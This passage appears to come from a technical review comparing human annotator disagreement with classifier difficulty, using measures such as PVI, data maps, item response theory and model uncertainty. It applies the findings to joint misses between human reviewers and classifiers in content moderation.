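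$$\mathrm{PVI}(x \to y) = \log_2 p(y \mid x) - \log_2 p(y \mid \text{blank}).$$

With three equally common labels, the second classifier gives each a probability of 1/3. If the first gives the reference label a probability of 0.9, the PVI is 1.43 bits. If it gives 0.1, the PVI is −1.74 bits, and the first classifier would have done better without the text.

On SNLI, average PVI was higher for items on which more annotators agreed with the reference label. The link between agreement and classifier difficulty is therefore not just a side effect of scoring items the classifier has trained on. Wrong reference labels could still explain part of it, since PVI depends on the reference label as much as confidence does, and some of the lowest-scoring items were mislabeled.

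Ethayarajh and colleagues also compared PVI scores across four models. For SNLI, the correlation between any two models' scores was above 0.80. For CoLA, where the task is to judge whether sentences are grammatical, the correlations were between 0.40 and 0.65. They attribute the difference to CoLA containing less information that these models can use, which makes the estimates noisier. If models agree only moderately about which items are hard, that limits how well a single model's difficulties can match those of people.

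One of their experiments used a dataset of posts labeled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The full text gave a classifier 0.724 bits of usable information about the label. When they removed everything except 50 potentially offensive words, 0.490 bits remained, about two thirds. A classifier that relies so heavily on a short list of words will probably struggle with hateful posts that avoid them, including some that people would easily recognize as hateful.

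Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, instead measure difficulty using the classifier's internal representations. A neural network processes an input in layers. After each layer, they find the 30 training items whose representations are closest to the input's and take the most common label among them. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which this label matches the network's final answer and continues to match it through all later layers. Networks tend to be less accurate on inputs with greater prediction depth, and their answers to those inputs tend to vary more from one training run to the next.

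They measured how many layers the network takes to settle on a label for each image, both when the image was in the training set and when it was held out. An image looks mislabeled if the network settles early on a different label when the image is held out, but takes many layers to reach the given label when it is in the training set. If the network takes many layers in both cases, the image is ambiguous with or without its label. For some images, the prediction settles early only if the network has trained on the label. These measurements partly separate the kinds of item that low confidence groups together, although the main evidence that the categories match human judgment is that the images look as if they belong in them.

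### Do the maps hold up?

A data map is weak evidence of difficulty if it changes with every training run or model. On WinoGrande, Swayamdipta and colleagues found an average correlation of at least 0.75 between runs for both confidence and variability. Different models produced maps with a similar shape, but an individual item could fall in a different region depending on the model.

Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, repeated the comparison with a newer model. They mapped a dataset of sentiment-labeled sentences with four models: RoBERTa, two others of its generation, and a version of Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 language model, adapted for classification. Human-written sentences stayed in broadly similar positions across the models. Those written by language models were less consistent, and some seemed easier or harder for particular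 models. A difficulty score from one classifier may therefore be a poor guide to difficulty for another when much of the data is synthetic. The study didn't examine whether people disagreed about the same sentences.

Much of this evidence also comes from models trained to choose from a fixed set of labels. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) notes that data maps and PVI were designed for that kind of training and extends difficulty scores to the fine-tuning of large language models.

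The most direct recent test of data maps against human uncertainty is *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026). It used images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and from a synthetic set of digit pairs blended by a program. About six of the 480 recruited annotators saw each image and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. The annotators were unanimous on 60 percent of the MNIST images but only 19 percent of the synthetic ones.

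The researchers trained three small neural networks on the new majority labels and mapped the images using the last five epochs of training. Images with unanimous labels clustered in the easy-to-learn region, while disputed ones spread over the whole map. On the synthetic images, average confidence was 0.92 for unanimous items and 0.73 for disputed ones. The rank correlation between confidence and the share of annotators who were unsure ranged from −0.34 to −0.47, depending on the network and the set of images. Images that were hard for people thus tended to be hard for the networks too, but with many exceptions.

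Training on soft labels strengthened the correlation to between −0.62 and −0.71 on MNIST. Some of that increase is expected, because soft labels push a network's confidence on its training images toward the annotators' votes. The correlation nearly disappeared when the networks trained on the synthetic set's original, machine-generated labels. The amount of overlap can therefore vary greatly with the labels, even for the same images.

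The results on held-out images are more relevant to a second check. When trained on majority labels, LeNet, the most accurate of the three networks, misclassified 6 percent of the unanimous MNIST images and 26 percent of the disputed ones. On the synthetic images, the error rates were 8 and 39 percent. Disputed images were four to five times as likely to produce an error, though the network still got most of them right. Some of these "errors" will be cases where the network chose the same label as a large minority of the annotators, because the reference label is still a vote of about six people.

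Pavlovic and colleagues warn against assuming that the same pattern holds for language, since digits are hard only because of how they look. Sandri and colleagues found that disagreement about offensive tweets comes mostly from subjectivity, and data maps of toxicity datasets are closer to that case.

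## Evidence from item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) estimates an item's difficulty from the answers of many test-takers. A data map follows a single classifier, so it can't show how often other classifiers trained the same way would get an item wrong. Testing organizations use IRT to build and score exams such as the GRE and the SAT, and researchers have applied it to chatbots, machine translation and a corpus of hate speech. The test-takers can be people or trained networks, so the same method can measure difficulty for both.

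### The Rasch model

The simplest IRT model, the Rasch model, gives each test-taker an ability $\theta$ and each item a difficulty $b$. Only the gap between them matters:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}.$$

A test-taker with ability 1 has a 0.73 chance of getting an item of difficulty 0 right, and a 0.27 chance with an item of difficulty 2. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 0.5.

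The two-parameter model multiplies the gap by the item's discrimination, $a$, so the exponent becomes $-a(\theta-b)$. Discrimination measures how much ability helps on that item. The table gives the chance of a correct answer on an item of difficulty 0.

| Discrimination | Ability −1 | Ability 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

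Researchers see only the answers, so they have to estimate ability and difficulty together. For any proposed values, the model gives a probability for each recorded answer. The calculation assumes that a test-taker's answers to different items are independent, given their ability, so the likelihood is the product of these probabilities. The best values are those that make the likelihood highest. The usual method assumes that abilities follow a bell curve. It starts with guessed difficulties and uses each test-taker's answers to estimate how likely each ability level is. It then adjusts the difficulties to fit and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

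The scale has no natural zero, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Researchers usually put zero at the average ability of the test-takers. If the average person gets an item right 88 percent of the time and the average network gets it right half the time, the item has a difficulty of −2 on the human scale and 0 on the machine scale. Those two numbers can't be compared directly, but researchers can check whether the items have the same order of difficulty on both scales.

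If every test-taker answers every item, Rasch difficulty ranks the items in the same order as a count of wrong answers. In that case, a rank correlation between human and machine Rasch difficulties is also a rank correlation between how hard the items are for humans and how hard they are for classifiers, as long as the reference labels are right.

### A test calibrated on people

In *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016) applied the method to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. They chose 90 pairs on which all five original annotators had agreed and 90 on which four of the five had agreed. About 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers then labeled each set.

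At least two thirds of the new workers agreed on a label for 82 percent of the unanimous pairs and 61 percent of the pairs with one dissenter. A single dissenting vote out of five therefore predicted more disagreement in a much larger group, but nearly a fifth of the unanimous pairs also fell short of two-thirds agreement.

To build a scale for measuring ability, the researchers removed pairs that didn't fit the model and kept 124 of the 180. One dropped pair was "A couple is back to back in formal attire" and "Two people are facing away from each other". Its discrimination was so low that more able workers were hardly more likely to choose the reference label. Dropping such a pair makes sense when building a test, but a harmful post with this property would be a serious problem in a moderation system because hiring more skilled reviewers wouldn't help catch it.

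The answers also suggested a separate ability for each of the three labels, so someone good at spotting contradictions wasn't necessarily good at recognizing when one sentence follows from another. Moderation would probably need separate scales for harmful and harmless posts, because a strict annotator tends to be right about harmful posts and wrong about harmless ones, and a single ability score averages the two. Only the scale for harmful posts is relevant to joint misses.

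Lalor and colleagues tested an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads text one word at a time. Its accuracy on contradictions was 88 percent when the original annotators had been unanimous and 79 percent when one had dissented. Its estimated ability was about the same on both sets, higher than that of 94 percent of the workers on the first and 96 percent on the second. So the harder pairs reduced the network's accuracy roughly as much as one would expect for a person of the same ability.

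### Predicting a network's errors from human difficulty

Results from one network and a few groups of items can't show whether this holds for individual items. In *Understanding Deep Learning Performance through an Examination of Test Set Difficulty*, Lalor, Wu and colleagues (2018) reused the SNLI pairs and added 134 snippets from film reviews, which 1,000 workers rated as positive or negative. They trained three kinds of network on amounts of data ranging from 100 examples to the full training sets of hundreds of thousands of sentence pairs and tens of thousands of review snippets. They then fitted a logistic regression that used an item's difficulty for people and the amount of training data to predict whether a network would label the item correctly.

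Every network had higher odds of answering correctly on items that were easier for people, at every training size. The odds also rose faster for easy items as the training data grew. For two of the networks, the odds on the hardest review snippets fell with more data.

More training data can therefore make a classifier more accurate while concentrating its remaining mistakes on items that people also find hard. The reviewers in the earlier example miss 2 percent of easy harmful inputs and 32 percent of the hard tenth. The classifier's miss rates here are invented.

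| Classifier | Misses, easy inputs | Misses, hard inputs | Misses overall | Both miss | Both miss, if independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less data | 20% | 40% | 22% | 1.64% | 1.10% |
| More data | 5% | 35% | 8% | 1.21% | 0.40% |

The classifier's own miss rate falls by almost two thirds, but joint misses fall by only about a quarter, so judging the improvement by the classifier's accuracy alone would greatly overestimate it.

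Some of the difficulty people had with the film reviews comes from the scoring. Workers could also answer "neutral", which the researchers counted as positive, so a worker who gave that answer for a lukewarm review was marked wrong if the reference label was negative. One of the hardest snippets for people, labeled negative, ends "Still, it gets the job done - a sleepy afternoon rental." A different rule for neutral answers could have made it much easier.

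### A thousand people and a thousand networks

Lalor, Wu and Yu (2019), in *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns*, made the comparison more direct by treating networks as test-takers too. For each task, they trained 1,000 LSTMs, each on a random sample of the training data with some labels replaced by wrong ones, which produced networks that ranged from poor to good. They also trained neural semantic encoders (NSEs), which are more complex and have an added memory. They fitted one Rasch model to the workers' answers and another to the networks' answers, then compared how the two models ranked the items by difficulty.

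| Task | LSTMs and people | NSEs and people | Two halves of the human data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inference (SNLI) | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Sentiment (film reviews) | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.99 |

Two random halves of the human data produced almost identical rankings (last column), so the much lower correlation between people and these networks reflects a real difference in which items were hard for each, not noise in the human answers.

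An item's difficulty ranks for people and for networks differed by an average of about 40 places for inference and 30 for sentiment. Unrelated rankings of the same lengths would differ by about 60 and 45 places, so the observed differences were only about a third smaller than chance would produce. If the difficulties follow a joint normal distribution, the rank correlation of 0.41 means that about 28 percent of the items in people's hardest tenth are also in the LSTMs' hardest tenth. The share is about 33 percent for the correlation of 0.50 and would be 10 percent for unrelated rankings.

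The share of 1,000 networks that get an item wrong estimates the item's difficulty for classifiers much better than one network's confidence does. But the share depends on how the networks were trained, and this procedure makes them weak on purpose, so an item they get wrong may be easy for a classifier that a company would deploy.

### What the mismatches mean for joint misses

Lalor and colleagues list the items whose ranks differed most. A rank of 1 is the easiest.

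| Item | Reference label | People | LSTMs | NSEs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Two dogs playing in snow" / "A cat sleeps on floor" | contradiction | 168 | 1 | 5 |
| A girl "is unwrapping an item" / she "is going to find out what is under the wrapping paper" | entailment | 55 | 172 | 176 |
| A review that recommends a film with just the name Anthony Hopkins | positive | 9 | 103 | 110 |
| A review that calls a film "stultifyingly contrived" but says it "gets the job done" | negative | 128 | 46 | 41 |

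The sentence pair about the dogs and the cat was among the hardest for people and the easiest of all for the LSTMs. Many workers chose "contradiction" and many chose "neutral", presumably because the answer depends on whether both sentences describe the same scene. If harmful posts were like this pair, hard for people but easy for the classifier, the classifier would catch the ones reviewers let through, and both would rarely miss the same post.

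The workers disagreed about a convention, and the networks had been trained on examples of how the dataset usually applies it, so the result doesn't show that the networks understood the pair better. They may not have needed both sentences, since Lalor and colleagues cite earlier findings that models can do well on this task using only the second one. Similarly, in moderation, reviewers may split on a post because the policy is unclear, while the classifier follows what the labelers usually did. The classifier is then a useful second check only if the labelers usually did what the policy's writers wanted.

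By contrast, the unwrapped item and the Anthony Hopkins review were easy for people, who could draw the inference or knew the actor, but hard for the networks, because the text gave them little useful information. A human reviewer could catch a harmful post of this kind, but only if someone shows it to them. A second network would have helped little, because the LSTMs and NSEs struggled with the same two items. Anthony Hopkins certainly appears in the training data of today's language models, so this particular gap has probably closed, but slang too new to be in that data could create a similar one.

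Items that are hard for both humans and classifiers cause most of their joint misses, but a list of mismatches leaves them out. One such item may be the contradiction that was hardest for the LSTMs, which pairs "Man sweeping trash outside a large statue" with "A man is on vacation". The researchers concede that "neutral" would be a reasonable label. They had also removed this pair from the human scale in 2016.

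### Do stronger models agree more with people?

Lalor and colleagues expected the correlation to rise further with more sophisticated models such as BERT, because the NSEs were closer to people than the LSTMs were. BERT is an early transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

In *Can Transformer Language Models Predict Psychometric Properties?*, Laverghetta, Nighojkar and colleagues (2021) tested 183 transformers, 57 LSTMs and 27 people on the same questions, 15 for each of seven kinds of inference. The researchers compared people and networks using the rank correlation between percentages of correct answers and the linear correlation between Rasch difficulties.

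| Kind of inference | Transformers, rank | LSTMs, rank | Transformers, linear | LSTMs, linear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negation within words | −0.28 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Prepositional phrases | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Word meanings | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.88 | −0.06 |
| Quantifiers | 0.57 | −0.22 | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| Propositional structure | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Richer logical structure | 0.28 | −0.03 | 0.16 | −0.05 |
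| World knowledge | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

Transformers matched people more closely than LSTMs did in six of the seven categories by rank correlation, but in only four by linear correlation. The average rank correlation was 0.54 for transformers and 0.20 for LSTMs, and the average linear correlation was 0.48 for transformers and 0.22 for LSTMs. These averages support the prediction, but the results for individual categories are imprecise. With 15 questions, a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.8. The researchers also chose categories in which training had improved the networks, which may have made a match more likely.

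The poor result for negation within words is less informative than it looks. People got over 90 percent of those questions right, compared with 55 percent for the networks. When people make so few mistakes, the questions vary little in how hard they are for people, so a correlation with difficulty for the networks is hard to detect. People and networks can also miss few of the same questions, whatever the correlation.

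A follow-up paper, *Predicting Human Psychometric Properties Using Computational Language Models* (Laverghetta, Nighojkar and colleagues, 2022), also reports that transformers predict the human results well in most categories.

Larger transformers haven't reliably matched human item difficulties more closely. He-Yueya, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Psychometric Alignment*, compared language models with 150 schoolchildren on 50 math questions. Rasch difficulties from different samples of children correlated at 0.93. When the researchers told models to answer as particular children would, the difficulties from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters correlated with the children's at between 0.50 and 0.58, depending on the prompt. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters reached at most 0.44, and GPT-4 only 0.20. But on a test of which words toddlers can say, the larger Llama model did best,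 at 0.61.

These models were imitating children, so part of the mismatch may reflect poor imitation. Mixing ordinary answers from ten models of varying ability didn't produce a strong match either. To help interpret such correlations, He-Yueya and colleagues simulated two groups answering 50 questions. When the groups shared all the difficulties, the correlation was about 0.95. It fell to 0.81 after they swapped the difficulties of ten questions in one group, and to 0.37 after they altered all 50. By that rough guide, the 2019 correlations of 0.33 to 0.50 suggest differences on most of the items rather than a few.

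Comparisons with newer models give similar results. *From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding* (2025) found no clear drop in language models' accuracy on GRE questions as difficulty rose, although human accuracy fell significantly. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) found that models had more trouble than people with Japanese quiz questions when the answer had no Wikipedia entry or was a number. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reports that newer models aren't necessarily better at estimating which questions students find hard.

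None of these newer studies trained a classifier on labels from the people it was compared with, as moderation systems do. The 2021 study comes closer, since many of its networks had been trained on crowdworkers' labels for the same kind of task. The 2019 prediction that better models would have item difficulties closer to those of humans therefore has some support for the step from LSTMs to transformers, but not as a general rule.

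### Negative discrimination and faulty labels

As models improve, more of their remaining "errors" may be faults in the reference labels. The two-parameter model offers a way to find them. Suppose there are two possible labels and the chance of choosing the true one is $1/(1+e^{-a(\theta-b)})$. If the reference label is wrong, a test-taker matches it only by making a mistake, and the chance of that is

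$$1-\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{a(\theta-b)}}.$$

A faulty label changes the discrimination parameter $a$ from positive to negative and leaves the rest of the formula the same, so better test-takers score worse on that item.

The Rasch model fixes discrimination at 1, so it can't represent the negative discrimination that a wrong label can produce. If the average test-taker gets an item of difficulty −2 right 88 percent of the time, a wrong label reduces the apparent success rate to 12 percent and raises the fitted difficulty to 2. One of the easiest items then appears to be one of the hardest for both people and networks.

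Mislabeled items could inflate the correlations from 2019, because humans and classifiers were scored against the same labels. If a share $p$ of items are mislabeled and therefore hardest for both groups, and the rankings are otherwise unrelated, the rank correlation is about $3p(1-p)$. Five percent of bad labels would produce a correlation of 0.14, and it would take about 16 percent to produce the reported 0.41 on their own. Bad labels were probably rare, since at least four of the five original annotators had agreed on every SNLI pair in the study, but they may account for part of the correlation.

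*Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative* (Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues, 2021) used negative discrimination to look for faulty labels. It fitted IRT models to the answers of 161 systems on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test with 11,873 questions. The question with the most negative discrimination was "Why did demand for rentals decrease?", for which the reference answer was that demand for higher-quality housing had increased.

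They then inspected ten questions from each of six groups and found many more faults among those with negative discrimination than among most of the others. But ten questions per group is very few, and the three inspectors often disagreed about what counted as a fault (their agreement score was only 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The result supports checking questions with negative discrimination by hand rather than deleting them automatically.

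Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, applied a related method to 114 models and about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. Their item response model includes a ceiling, which is the highest chance an extremely able model could have of matching the reference label. For each item, they compared how well the data fit with the ceiling set to 1 and to 0. A better fit at 0 indicates that stronger models are less likely to match the reference label. Of the 200 items with the strongest signal, 95 percent were mislabeled. One reference answer stated that women in Japan are expected to take the lead in business meetings.

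The 95 percent figure depends on GPT-5.4, which combined judgments from several strong models. Those models may make some of the same mistakes as the models under test, so a check by human experts would be more independent.

### Why machine answers alone aren't enough

Checking for negative discrimination can miss errors that classifiers inherit from their training labels, like those on the coded slur. If the training and test data contain the same mistake, better classifiers will reproduce it more reliably, so the item will have positive discrimination and look like a good test question. *β³-IRT* (2019) also found that most items with negative discrimination had wrong labels, but warns that the signal works only when the training data contain very few errors.

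Two of the benchmark studies contain possible examples of models that learned a dataset's faults. Rodriguez and colleagues found that questions with low discrimination, which are prone to labeling errors, were hard for every notable system they examined except one, which they describe as overfitted. Land and Bikel found something similar among reward models, which score chatbot answers by how good people are likely to find them. One reward model agreed with 78 percent of the labels that their method had identified as wrong, compared with 38 percent for its peers. Its developers may have trained it on data that overlapped with the benchmark or tuned it too closely to public tests. Its answers aren't enough to tell which happened, but in either case reproducing the errors raises its benchmark score.

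A correct label can also look faulty. Suppose reviewers correctly label a new slur as offensive, but language models classify it as harmless, and the stronger models do so more consistently. A faulty label would produce the same pattern of answers, so an automatic clean-up could delete one of the few examples that would have taught a classifier that the slur is offensive.

Items on which every model gives the same answer are even less informative. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 of them before fitting, many from safety tests, although the models all answered most of them correctly. In 2021, *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* found that every model failed about 16 percent of the questions in NewsQA, a reading comprehension test. Whether human review would catch those mistakes depends on whether people find the questions easy or just as hard, and a fit to model answers alone cannot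 show that, however many models it includes.

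## Annotator disagreement compared with model uncertainty

A classifier's predictive uncertainty is the easiest difficulty score to compare with annotator disagreement because it is available for any input, labeled or not. Most comparisons find a weak match between the two. But several of the same studies find that classifiers make more mistakes on items that divide people, and these mistakes cause joint misses whether or not the classifier was uncertain.

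### Why researchers collected more votes

Most datasets keep one to five labels per item, which is too few to tell a real division of opinion from a careless answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, took 100 sentence pairs from each of five inference datasets and showed each pair to 50 Mechanical Turk workers. The workers used a slider to rate how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first. After removing unreliable workers and pairs with too few ratings, the researchers had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

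If disagreement were only noise, the ratings for a pair should cluster around one value. The researchers fitted each pair's ratings with a single bell curve and with a mixture that could have several, then tested both on ten held-out ratings. For 20 percent of the pairs, the mixture gave a second cluster more than a fifth of the weight, and these mixtures rarely predicted the held-out ratings worse than a single curve. In one such pair, people disagreed about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful.

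In a separate experiment with text from Wikipedia, workers disagreed more when they saw more context. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 for single words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Longer texts take more effort to read, which could explain some of the increase, but the evidence that workers split into separate camps was also stronger for sentences and paragraphs than for words. Showing reviewers the rest of a thread may therefore not resolve their disagreement about a post.

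Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also trained BERT on each dataset and compared its probabilities with the distribution of human ratings. They used only pairs for which BERT's most probable label was also the most common human one. Even on these pairs, the two distributions differed by much more than sampling error could explain. BERT's uncertainty seemed to depend more on the dataset than on the pair. In one dataset, BERT nearly always divided its probability among several labels, while in SNLI it typically put it all on one.

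Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 votes on each of 4,645 items. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, includes 1,514 pairs from SNLI and 1,599 from MNLI, a similar dataset that draws on sources such as fiction and phone calls. The rest come from a task in which people choose the likelier explanation for how a short story unfolds. Workers first had to pass a test, and about a tenth of the items they then saw had known answers.

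The researchers used only SNLI and MNLI pairs on which three of the five original annotators had agreed. They collected 100 new labels for each pair, and the majority label changed for 25 percent of the SNLI pairs and 32 percent of the MNLI pairs. For example, three of the original annotators had decided that a woman wearing headphones on a bench must be listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new annotators said she might or might not be.

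Nie and colleagues tested nine models. Accuracy was about 90 percent on the items annotators agreed on most and about 50 percent on those they agreed on least. Some of that drop comes from scoring against the majority label. If 55 percent of people choose that label, a classifier that chooses labels at the same rates as people will match it only 55 percent of the time.

The scoring doesn't fully explain the models' errors, though. When a second group of 100 people labeled a sample of the items, their majority label matched the first group's on 94 percent of the SNLI pairs and 86 percent of the MNLI pairs. The best model matched the first group's majority on 79 percent of the full SNLI set and 64 percent of the full MNLI set. Most of these disputed items therefore had a stable majority label, which the models often missed.

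The models' probabilities matched the annotators' votes poorly. On MNLI, the probabilities from all nine models were slightly further from the annotators' vote shares than if each label had simply been assigned a probability of one third.

### Measures with and without the reference label

Mickus and colleagues used ChaosNLI for a broader comparison, with 29 models and eleven measures of difficulty. They trained 24 of the models, all small versions of BERT, on the full SNLI or MNLI training set. The other five are language models with about a billion parameters, including Llama 3.2 and OLMo. The researchers split each training set into five parts and trained each of these five models on each part, producing 25 classifiers per dataset. They also used DynaSent, a collection of sentences in which five workers labeled the sentiment of each sentence.

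Six of the eleven measures don't need a reference label. Three of these are the minority share of the classifiers' votes, the entropy of those votes, and the average entropy of the classifiers' probabilities. The other three use conformal prediction, which turns a classifier's probabilities into a set of labels that should include the right one with a chosen frequency, such as 95 percent. An item whose set contains all three labels counts as harder than one whose set contains only one.

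The other five measures use the reference label. The first two are the share of classifiers that get the item wrong and the share of checkpoints saved during training that get it wrong. The third is one minus the average probability given to the reference label during training, as in a data map. The last two measure how soon a classifier settles on the reference label, counted in training steps or in network layers.

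For each type of measure, the table shows the highest rank correlation with human disagreement. The last column gives the chance that an item most of the classifiers got wrong had more human disagreement than one they got right, where 50 percent would mean no relationship. Mickus and colleagues tested this only on SNLI and MNLI.

| Dataset | Classifiers | Without reference label | With reference label | Wrong items more disputed |
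| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI | small | 0.39 | 0.44 | 72% |
| SNLI | larger | 0.28 | 0.37 | 67% |
| MNLI | small | 0.01 | 0.15 | 58% |
| MNLI | larger | 0.18 | 0.25 | 61% |
| DynaSent | small | 0.13 | 0.14 | – |
| DynaSent | larger | 0.15 | 0.19 | – |

Even the highest correlation, 0.44, is within the range that Lalor and colleagues found between people and networks (0.33 to 0.50), so annotator disagreement and model uncertainty can still differ on many items.

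The share of classifiers that get an item wrong is the measure closest to classifier difficulty. On SNLI, its correlation with the entropy of human votes was 0.40 for the small classifiers and 0.35 for the larger ones. On MNLI, the correlations were only 0.12 and 0.17, respectively.

These figures probably understate the relationship in ordinary data, because the original annotators had disagreed on every SNLI and MNLI pair in ChaosNLI, and leaving out easy pairs usually lowers a correlation. When Nie and colleagues collected 50 votes on each of 100 SNLI pairs that the original annotators had agreed on, the average entropy was 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the disputed SNLI pairs. Mickus and colleagues also note that they didn't tune each model for its task, and that more accurate classifiers might match people better.

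Without the reference label, the coded slur in the earlier example looks as easy as the greeting, because the classifier predicts both with high confidence. In Mickus and colleagues' data, the measures without a reference label likewise gave low difficulty scores both to items that almost every classifier got right and to items that almost every classifier got wrong.

Measures that use the reference label have an advantage in any comparison with human disagreement, because the label is the annotators' majority vote and so contains information about their judgments. But new posts have no reference label, so a system that decides which ones to send to reviewers can only use the other measures, which match human disagreement less well.

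### How mistakes can follow disagreement when uncertainty doesn't

For the small classifiers on MNLI, the measures that don't use a reference label had correlations with human disagreement between −0.02 and 0.01. Yet these classifiers made more of their mistakes on disputed items. An invented example with 200 items shows how both can be true.

| Items | Number | Classifier unsure | Classifier wrong |
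| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annotators agree | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| Annotators split | 100 | 20 | 30 |

The classifier is unsure equally often on items where annotators agree and items where they split, so its uncertainty has no correlation with disagreement. But it makes three times as many mistakes on the items where they split. When an item it got wrong is compared with one it got right, annotators disagreed more about the first 66 percent of the time, counting ties as half. This is within the range that Mickus and colleagues report.

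The classifier is confident in at least 10 of its 30 mistakes on items that annotators disagreed about, so reviewers who see only uncertain items would miss these mistakes. Reviewers who independently check every item would see them, but people often disagree about such items. A near-zero correlation between uncertainty and disagreement is therefore not evidence that the two checks fail independently.

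The percentages in the table can also look more impressive than the correlations, even when they describe much the same relationship. If the classifiers get 30 percent of items wrong, a table entry of 72 percent corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.35 between classifier error and annotator disagreement, and an entry of 58 percent corresponds to about 0.13.

Part of the problem may be that training on majority labels penalizes a classifier for giving any probability to the minority's choice, so Mickus and colleagues also trained classifiers on DynaSent with soft labels. For the larger models, the correlation between average entropy and human disagreement rose from 0.12 to 0.20, and the highest correlation for any measure rose from 0.19 to 0.23. But the correlation for the share of classifiers that failed rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Soft labels seem to have affected how sure the classifiers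 were more than which items they got wrong.

The small models gained less. For the larger models, one of the conformal measures correlated negatively with either kind of label. The researchers suspect the small training set caused this, since it didn't happen when they used more of the data. Soft labels made from five votes are also crude, because they can only express shares in steps of 20 percent.

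### Faces and photographs

The same split between uncertainty and mistakes appears with images. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, compared eight vision models with people on two datasets. In FER+, up to ten people labeled the emotion in each of 3,572 small grayscale test images of faces. In CIFAR-10H, 51 people per image sorted 10,000 small photographs into ten kinds of animal or vehicle.

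The rank correlation between a single model's predictive uncertainty and the entropy of the human votes ranged from 0.41 to 0.55 for faces and from 0.24 to 0.35 for photographs. Averaging the predictive entropy of all eight models raised the correlations only slightly, to 0.57 for faces and 0.36 for photographs. Singh and Pakrashi conclude that model uncertainty largely does not track human ambiguity.

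They also sorted the images by whether the people and the models were unanimous.

| Images | People | Number | Models split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faces | unanimous | 1,001 | 19% |
| Faces | split | 2,571 | 54% |
| Photographs | unanimous | 3,565 | 7% |
| Photographs | split | 6,435 | 22% |

The models were about three times as likely to split when people did. Singh and Pakrashi focus more on the images where people split and all eight models agreed, which make up 50 percent of the photographs and 33 percent of the faces. They consider these a critical failure because the models' agreement hides the disagreement among people.

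Counting every split vote as real disagreement overstates how ambiguous the photographs are, because one dissenting vote out of 51 is enough to make a split. If every annotator mislabeled 2 percent of images at random, only 36 percent of images would be unanimous ($0.98^{51} \approx 0.36$), which matches the share in the data. Real disagreement is certainly less evenly spread, but many of these splits must be mistakes on clear pictures. Most of the models misclassified only 8 of the 5,044 photographs in question.

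The faces are a better test because a face counts as split only if at least one vote in ten differs from the majority. When people split but the models all agreed, most of the models were wrong on 103 of 1,195 faces, or 9 percent. When the models split too, most of them were wrong on 497 of 1,376, or 36 percent. So among faces that divided people, 83 percent of the mistakes occurred where the models also disagreed. A system that sent a face to human reviewers whenever the models disagreed would flag most of these mistakes, even though it would miss nearly half of the disputed faces. But the reviewers would be judging faces on which people differ, so it isn't clear how many of the mistakes they would correct.

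Singh and Pakrashi suggest that the match was closer for faces because the face models had trained on the majority label of several annotators, while the training photographs had only one label each. Alternatively, the photographs may have varied too little in difficulty to show a close match, since people rarely differed much about them and the models got nearly all of them right. The two datasets differ in too many ways to separate these explanations.

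### The same statement with a caption or a photograph

Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, avoided some of these confounds by keeping the annotators and the statements the same. SNLI's first sentences are photo captions, so the researchers could replace each caption with its photograph. Five annotators judged each of 225 statements against the caption and later against the photograph, explaining each choice and rating their confidence from 1 to 6.

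Disagreement was higher with the photograph than with the caption for 85 statements and lower for 63, even though the photograph supplies details that the caption leaves out. The average entropy was about the same with captions (0.47) and photographs (0.54). Which statements are hard for people thus depends partly on whether they see a caption or a photograph.

The annotators were also fairly sure of themselves when they disagreed. With captions, their confidence averaged 5.4 on statements with a 5–0 vote and 4.7 on those with a 3–2 vote. A reviewer who picks the minority answer may therefore feel no need for a second opinion.

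The researchers gave the same statements to 13 models that process both text and images, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They didn't train the models on the annotators' labels. The models were less accurate on disputed statements in both the caption and photograph versions, especially the photograph version. Their predictive entropy correlated weakly with human uncertainty, whether measured by the annotators' votes or by their confidence. The median correlation was 0.24 with captions and 0.15 with photographs.

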